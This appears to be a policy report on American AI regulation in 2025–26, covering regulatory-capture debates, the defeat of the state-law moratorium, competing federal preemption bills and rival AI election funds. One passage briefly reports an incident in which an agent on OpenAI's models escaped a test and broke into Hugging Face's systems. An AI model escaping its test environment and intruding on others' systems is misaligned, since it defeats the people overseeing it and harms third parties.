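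Another defence is that AI leaders' fears came before their companies' revenue, as Sam Altman's writing in 2015 and Amodei's early quarrels at OpenAI show. They probably did not invent the fears to sell a product. But people with sincere fears can still choose the version of a rule that suits their company.

Kahn thought the dispute overlooked the public's interest. He wrote that food-safety rules probably favour large restaurant chains, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison supports the principle that rules can favour large companies and still benefit the public. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so competition among restaurants is a poor guide to competition among labs.

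### Research on capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews to find out what capture of American AI policy would look like. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with anonymous policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They define capture as industry influence that leads to an outcome against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good rule does not count.

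Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks describe. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, such as promoting the idea of a race with China, as an important channel of influence, and in 13 they identified direct lobbying. Only three experts discussed using AI rules to affect competition. One of them said that developers were not seeking a competitive advantage from rules because they had yet to sell AI successfully. Another thought the idea made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars.

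The first of those reasons no longer holds. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. The second still applies, since a $30 million compliance cost would add only 3% to a billion-dollar training run. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues a motive that fits SB 53 better. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much.

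Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They spoke before the fight over SB 1047 and could report only what outsiders saw, so the interviews are useful evidence of what informed people feared in early 2024 but much weaker evidence of what the companies intended.

Later research has counted tactics but has not settled the question of motive. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues treat this argument, which Sacks uses against capture, as an excuse for capture.

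The researchers' numbers depend heavily on which articles they chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Two people labelled each article. They initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and settled their differences by discussion. The paper does not measure how much capture occurs.

Legal scholars have raised a similar worry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, needs concentrated resources and leaves regulators knowing less than the companies. Officials therefore ask the dominant companies for advice. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones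 to keep rivals out.

### Tests of sincere and self-serving support

A company that wanted to burden small competitors would resist exempting them. Anthropic supported exempting them from SB 53, which is good evidence against the claim that it used that law to attack startups. The exemption did Anthropic little harm, though, because companies below the threshold took little business from it. Amodei also had his reputation in mind, saying in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. OpenAI looks worse on this test, because the liability shield it backed in Illinois would have benefited large labs.

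A company reveals more by supporting a duty it does not already meet. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Several of the changes it requested to SB 1047 reduced its own exposure, and it endorsed SB 53 without the shared liability it had once offered to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI both later supported annual audits in Illinois, which will add to their obligations from 2028. Amodei's current proposals go much further and would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, but they will not bind the company unless Congress passes them.

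A sincere position should also stay the same when business interests change. Altman told Elon Musk in 2015 that their future lab would support all regulation, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047 once it had a large business to protect. Amodei kept arguing for chip controls after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. In a public statement on the Pentagon dispute in February 2026, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this also keeps Claude away from possible competitors.

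Opponents of regulation should face the same test. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. A year later, just as Meta's new AI division had models to release, he presented wide access as the main protection against those risks. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the timing also suited Meta's business. Huang's support for open models has always matched Nvidia's interest in selling more chips, so this test cannot show whether he would still hold the view if it hurt Nvidia's business.

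Salop and Scheffman asked whether the dominant firm profits, its competitors suffer and customers end up worse off, questions that can be answered without judging the firm's sincerity. For AI, signs of harm would include developers holding their revenue or training runs just below a threshold, or abandoning a frontier model because of compliance costs. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. California's Department of Technology must make recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether SB 53's thresholds still single out well-resourced developers at the frontier.

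## The left-right alliance against overriding state AI laws

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to override state AI laws, with support from the White House and several large technology companies, but the Senate rejected the attempt by 99 votes to 1. Opponents included Republican governors, Democratic senators, labour unions, child-safety groups, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Anthropic. Their different reasons for defending state laws mattered little while they only had to stop a bill, but have mattered more since some of them began drafting federal bills of their own.

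### Agreeing on an action but not on the reasons

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a libertarian and a trade unionist might vote together against workplace cameras, one to protect privacy and the other to protect workers from their managers.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They thought such agreements suit problems that need urgent action while the underlying disagreement shows no sign of ending. They had in mind researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about the long-term dangers of much more capable AI. Both groups could support rules on military AI or disinformation, for instance. If the groups quarrelled in public instead, policymakers might treat them as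 competing interest groups and listen to neither.

One of their historical examples was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They kept close agreement on concrete policy goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting the systems.

Stix and Maas also explained two ways these agreements fail. The members never work out where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. If they agree only on a vague principle, they may put off their real disagreements without getting a usable policy. The alliance over state AI laws is much broader than the one Stix and Maas proposed, but it has run into both problems.

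### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

The Senate was handling the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around this rule, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. The committee released the text on June 5, the day Trump and Elon Musk fell out in public. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium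 from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that $500 million in new broadband money was at stake.

The change may have solved the procedural problem, but it created a political one. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because their states already had AI rules they valued and because the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk. Even senators with no view on AI safety now had a reason to oppose the measure.

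According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the opposition ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

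The governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state limits on what technology companies may do to children, and unions wanted states to remain free to protect workers. Bannon told his audience that the measure was a gift to Big Tech. AI safety groups feared that the moratorium would block the only legislatures working on rules for frontier models. Dario Amodei shared that fear and opposed the moratorium, but he did not oppose preemption in general because he wanted a federal transparency standard to replace the state rules.

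Most of this pressure fell on Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Her state had a thriving music industry and a 2024 law protecting performers from AI copies of their voices. She also argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. In the last days of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of these laws. But the exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could have challenged the exempted laws in court. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called the compromise a wolf in sheep's clothing.

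Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after striking it, IAPP reported, although Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". She told the Senate that it had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI copies of performers, while the states had acted. She then joined Cantwell, Markey and the Republican Susan Collins to propose deleting the moratorium. The Senate voted to delete it at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

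The 99 votes to delete the moratorium overstate the alliance's strength. Cruz himself voted to delete it once it was clear that it would lose, and the only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole bill. The small number of Republican defections the alliance needed is a better measure. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them were enough to delete the moratorium if every Democrat voted to do so.

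Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes that he didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators. They probably mattered most, because Republican senators had little reason to fear a teachers' union.

### The executive order

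Late in 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but again lacked support. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, much the same threat that the Senate had refused to enact.

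Alan Butler, who runs the privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, argued that a president cannot repeal a state law. He made this argument against both the order and the administration's later moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority.

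But the administration could discourage states without winning in court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, the Justice Department and Musk's xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker law based mostly on notices to the public.

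Utah and Colorado show that the alliance's influence depends on where a decision is made. In the US Senate, its members could threaten a vote, but they had no comparable way to counter a White House letter to one state legislator or the cost of defending a lawsuit. Colorado had been arguing about its law for two years, though, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change that was coming anyway. In Utah, Fiefia defied the White House and still beat a sitting senator in the June Republican primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back.

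### From a ceiling to a floor

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired a three-year freeze on state laws with federal duties for frontier developers.

This offer did not satisfy the states' defenders. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen both criticised it. The chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision in court against other state measures. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock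 (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of the preemption.

Trade groups had a serious case for one national rule. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. Small companies would find such conflicts hardest to manage. The CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. That figure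 rests on the group's own assumptions. Conflicts over age checks also have little bearing on frontier safety, on which the three leading state laws are nearly identical.

In July Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption. Their FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people that use AI, and enforce general laws. Whether or not they intended it, this was a shrewd way to divide the alliance, because child-safety groups and most governors would have kept the laws they cared about, while AI safety groups would have lost the power to improve on Congress's rules through state law. Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations.

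A bipartisan Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By October, a deal seemed a long way off, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

Anthropic then alienated some of its 2025 allies with a draft bill that it had been circulating among lawmakers and that leaked in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The state laws that Anthropic had endorsed cover those subjects. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term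 risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suspected that business interests had won.

The draft was consistent with Anthropic's earlier statements that it preferred a federal law. But it also suited the company, whose models the Commerce Department had restricted in June without going to a judge. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that left states free to go further. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind or only his tactics.

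Trahan also changed course, publishing an outline on November 19 of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a federal law replaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two other main bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, took the same approach to state law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

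| Proposal in 2026 | Main federal rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Duties for large frontier developers | Blocks laws on how developers build models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | Blocks new duties on developers in these areas |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Safety plans, outside reviews, incident reports; a judge can halt a model | Overrides some laws in these areas |
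| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluations and a power to block, without binding safety standards | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government testers inside labs, binding standards, a power to block | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approval required before release | Stronger laws survive |

Under floor preemption, somebody has to decide whether the state or federal law is stronger. This may be unclear if, for example, a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal law. Courts would probably have to compare the laws provision by provision, and companies would have a reason to sue.

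### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, between the Senate vote and Trump's order, an even more varied group signed a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 pause letter, organised it. According to the text printed by Gizmodo, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

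Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Other signers included the conservative radio host Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names on the day of publication, and the Future of Life Institute soon reported more than 15,000.

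The organisers also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should wait until developers could show it was safe or controllable. The Daily Beast reported that only 5% supported development without regulation. An organisation campaigning for a prohibition commissioned the poll, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But a separate 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

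Unlike the moratorium's opponents, the signers had not agreed on a policy. The statement did not specify how much scientific agreement would count as a consensus, who would measure public support or who would enforce the prohibition. Even the word "prohibition" was open to interpretation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone who wanted superintelligence never to exist and someone who wanted a licensing system could both sign the same text. This resembles the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

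The statement did not stop any lab. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had ignored the same group's earlier call for a pause. The New York Times reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, later proposed permanently outlawing superintelligence and halting work on advanced AI until the country has a federal regulator. By November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) was listing such bans among the ideas gaining support in both parties. Of the three main bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the statement. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, Hashim and colleagues report.

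The statement is hard to credit for these proposals, because an incident in July 2026 explains their timing much better. An agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The statement may still have made it easier for politicians of both parties to take such positions.

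### Blocking a law and writing one

Members of the alliance only had to agree that the moratorium should go in order to defeat it, but a federal safety law requires them to agree on who tests models, what happens if a model fails and what states may still do. On a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, Fiefia argued that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government took on catastrophic risks. Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Nine days earlier, the National Governors Association had taken a position close to Fiefia's, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

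That position could be awkward for AI safety groups. The California, New York and Illinois laws are about catastrophic risk, and the governors were willing to let the federal government oversee national risks. If Congress passed a weak frontier law and left everything else to the states, many of those who defended state authority in 2025 might accept it.

The record so far fits the claim that the alliance is better at blocking legislation than at passing it. It helped defeat preemption in Congress twice in 2025, and no federal law on frontier AI had passed by December 4, 2026. But this is weak evidence about this alliance in particular, because almost any group finds it easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one. The technology industry could not get preemption passed even with money, a sympathetic president and Republican majorities in both houses.

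The members' differences do not always seem to be an obstacle in state legislatures. The Illinois House, for example, passed its audit law unanimously. Legislators there did not have to settle the question of federal versus state power, which divides the alliance most, and they could copy most of the text from California and New York.

Blocking preemption may also have helped the alliance get stronger federal proposals later. In May 2026 Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported all three state laws, said in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". The article predicted that no federal deal could now succeed without outside audits. The FRONTIER Act included them two months later, and by December the main bills also gave the government power to block models. This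 sequence supports Wisor's claim, though the Hugging Face incident and the midterm elections also encouraged stronger proposals. His group has an interest in presenting state laws as a source of strength.

The new Congress will be a better test of the alliance. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which a minority can use to delay most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override him. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has so far sponsored or cosponsored any of the three main bills. She praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", the same argument that united Republicans and Democrats against the moratorium.

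## Rival election funds

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate deleted the ten-year ban on state AI laws, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a fund to help elect a Congress friendlier to the industry. Supporters of stricter rules soon started a rival fund, Public First. The two networks spent about $117 million on the 2026 elections, by the largest count. Most of each network's candidates won, but many of them ran in safe seats, so the results are weak evidence of whether the money changed what legislators do.

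### How the money moves

Super PACs must report their donors' names to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the main super PAC in a network passes money to smaller ones that each work within one party. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, FEC records show that Think Big, which backs Democrats, gets most of its money from Leading the Future. Finding out who paid for a Think Big advertisement therefore requires looking up both committees' reports.

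Each network also has a nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Campaigning for or against candidates cannot be a nonprofit's main activity, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take this to mean less than half of its spending. But a nonprofit can praise a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Public First's nonprofit ran advertisements that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

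| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, to the nonprofit only |
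| Position | One light national framework in place of state rules | Stronger safeguards; no preemption without them |

### Who pays

The sums for Leading the Future's largest donors come from FEC records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists as donors the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Transformer found in 2026 that the group had disclosed only $50 million in donations. Pledges probably account for much of the gap, since a fund can announce a pledge immediately but reports the money only when it arrives.

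Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) complained in its announcement that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, and many journalists assumed that Anthropic's money would pay for campaign advertising. When Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, Anthropic revealed that it had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer noted that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for its rival.

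Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. This time it said publicly that the nonprofit could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the nonprofit can use other donors' money for campaigns. A nonprofit must also keep its election work below about half of its spending, so each extra dollar it spends on education lets it spend nearly another dollar on elections.

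Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Carson told CNBC that the nonprofit's other donors included employees of OpenAI and Google. The nonprofit does not publish a list of its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its money came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

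OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, the Center for Political Accountability (2026) reports. On June 1, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given money to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

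Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord on AI safety for the company in September. The group he had funded opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". His gifts also went beyond AI policy. Gizmodo reports that he and his wife gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. The gifts are therefore good evidence of what Brockman wanted, or at least of whose favour he sought, but weak evidence of OpenAI's aims.

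### The strategy copied from crypto

Leading the Future borrowed its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. They spent more than $40 million of that supporting Bernie Moreno, the Ohio Republican who unseated Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost in California's Senate primary. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, is also a spokesperson for Fairshake.

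The aim is deterrence. If a fund spends $8 million to defeat one opponent, members of Congress who believe they might be next may keep quiet. Spending that much against each of the 535 members would cost nearly $4.3 billion.

The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026) notes that Fairshake's advertisements did not mention crypto. Voters heard ordinary reasons to like or dislike a candidate, while politicians knew who had paid for the advertisements and why. This tactic works best when most voters have no opinion on the issue that concerns the industry. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that crypto mattered to few Americans, whereas anger about AI was growing quickly in both parties. Candidates could therefore appeal to voters by publicizing an AI fund's attacks on them.

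Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said that Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect punishment if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### The New York primary

In October 2025 Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so heavily Democratic that the primary would probably decide his successor.

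Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target the next month. Weigel wrote at the time that Bores wasn't close to being the frontrunner and that the attack had boosted his campaign. By February 2026, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). One early advertisement against him argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

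Yet Leading the Future supported the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Since the group already had a law it could accept, its spending seems more like a warning to other legislators than an attempt to change New York's rules.

Bores lost on June 23 with 35.0% of the vote. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39.1%, and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, finished a distant third. Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher. A super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

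Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in support of him vary more. On the night of the primary, NOTUS put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, and later reports put it at $15 million. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the super PACs that supported Bores because of AI safety. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded one of them, You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

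### What the primary can show

Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but its money may not have caused his defeat. The AI money supporting Bores was about 1.6 to 2.4 times the AI money against him, depending on the estimate. Lasher was also expected to win and had $10 million in help from outside the AI networks.

The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. He also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin has an interest in this reading, although Weigel's article supports his account of where Bores started. At least $13 million in friendly advertising could also explain much of Bores's rise, though Public First might not have spent it if Leading the Future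 had stayed out of the race.

The voters chose a candidate who supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat.

Lasher's victory weakens the warning. Since nobody attacked Lasher for supporting a safety law, a legislator could conclude from the race that supporting one is harmless but being its best-known sponsor is risky. That conclusion could still matter, because a bill needs someone willing to lead the fight for it.

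The primary also hurt Leading the Future. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to June 30, and that its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. In September, the Brockmans cancelled a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from staff. In mid-October, Conway also said he would not donate again.

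### The November results

Days after the November election, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by NDTV Profit that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races still uncalled. Of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, 10 had won. Leading the Future, the industry's fund, had the higher win rate, but the two groups chose different kinds of races. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and had little record on AI.

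Both networks largely stayed out of contested general elections. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which based its calculation on FEC records and independent race ratings. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

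Even in a safe seat, spending before the primary can change who goes to Congress. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes three reliably Republican districts where Leading the Future's candidates faced challengers from their own party. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the group's 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to face theirs. These results are a better way to judge the group than its November results, but they include both hard and easy contests, and two of the candidates in those three Republican districts already had Trump's endorsement.

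White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* applies a stricter test by separating competitive races from safe ones. The side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. However, most of that money came from crypto, including more than $64 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won anyway. The table below covers only the AI networks and draws on White and Stan; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's (2026) *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and TechCrunch's reporting, as summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

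| Contested race | Network and approximate spending | Candidate it favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC, $4.8 million | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Aaron Flint, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Lost |
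| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, over $300,000 in the primaries | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the incumbent | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |

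Leading the Future's side lost three of these four races, and Public First's side won two of three. But party explains the results better than AI policy does. Both Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Democrats had an exceptionally good election, winning at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, as Lau and colleagues report. A fund that favoured Republicans in close races would have done badly whatever its position on AI.

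### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the same election range from $44 million to $117 million, mainly because they cover different dates and committees.

| What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|
| Both networks, House and Senate candidates, to the end of June (CNBC) | At least $44 million |
| Both networks, all primaries (Sledge) | $50.7 million |
| All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign (White's tracker, cited by Stan) | $79 million |
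| Both networks, whole campaign (NDTV Profit) | About $117 million |

The highest total combines at least $54 million from Leading the Future with more than $63 million from Public First. Public First supplied its own figure, which may include advertising by its nonprofit. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which a count of congressional races would leave out. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. White's headline figure of $250 million is higher because it also includes crypto.

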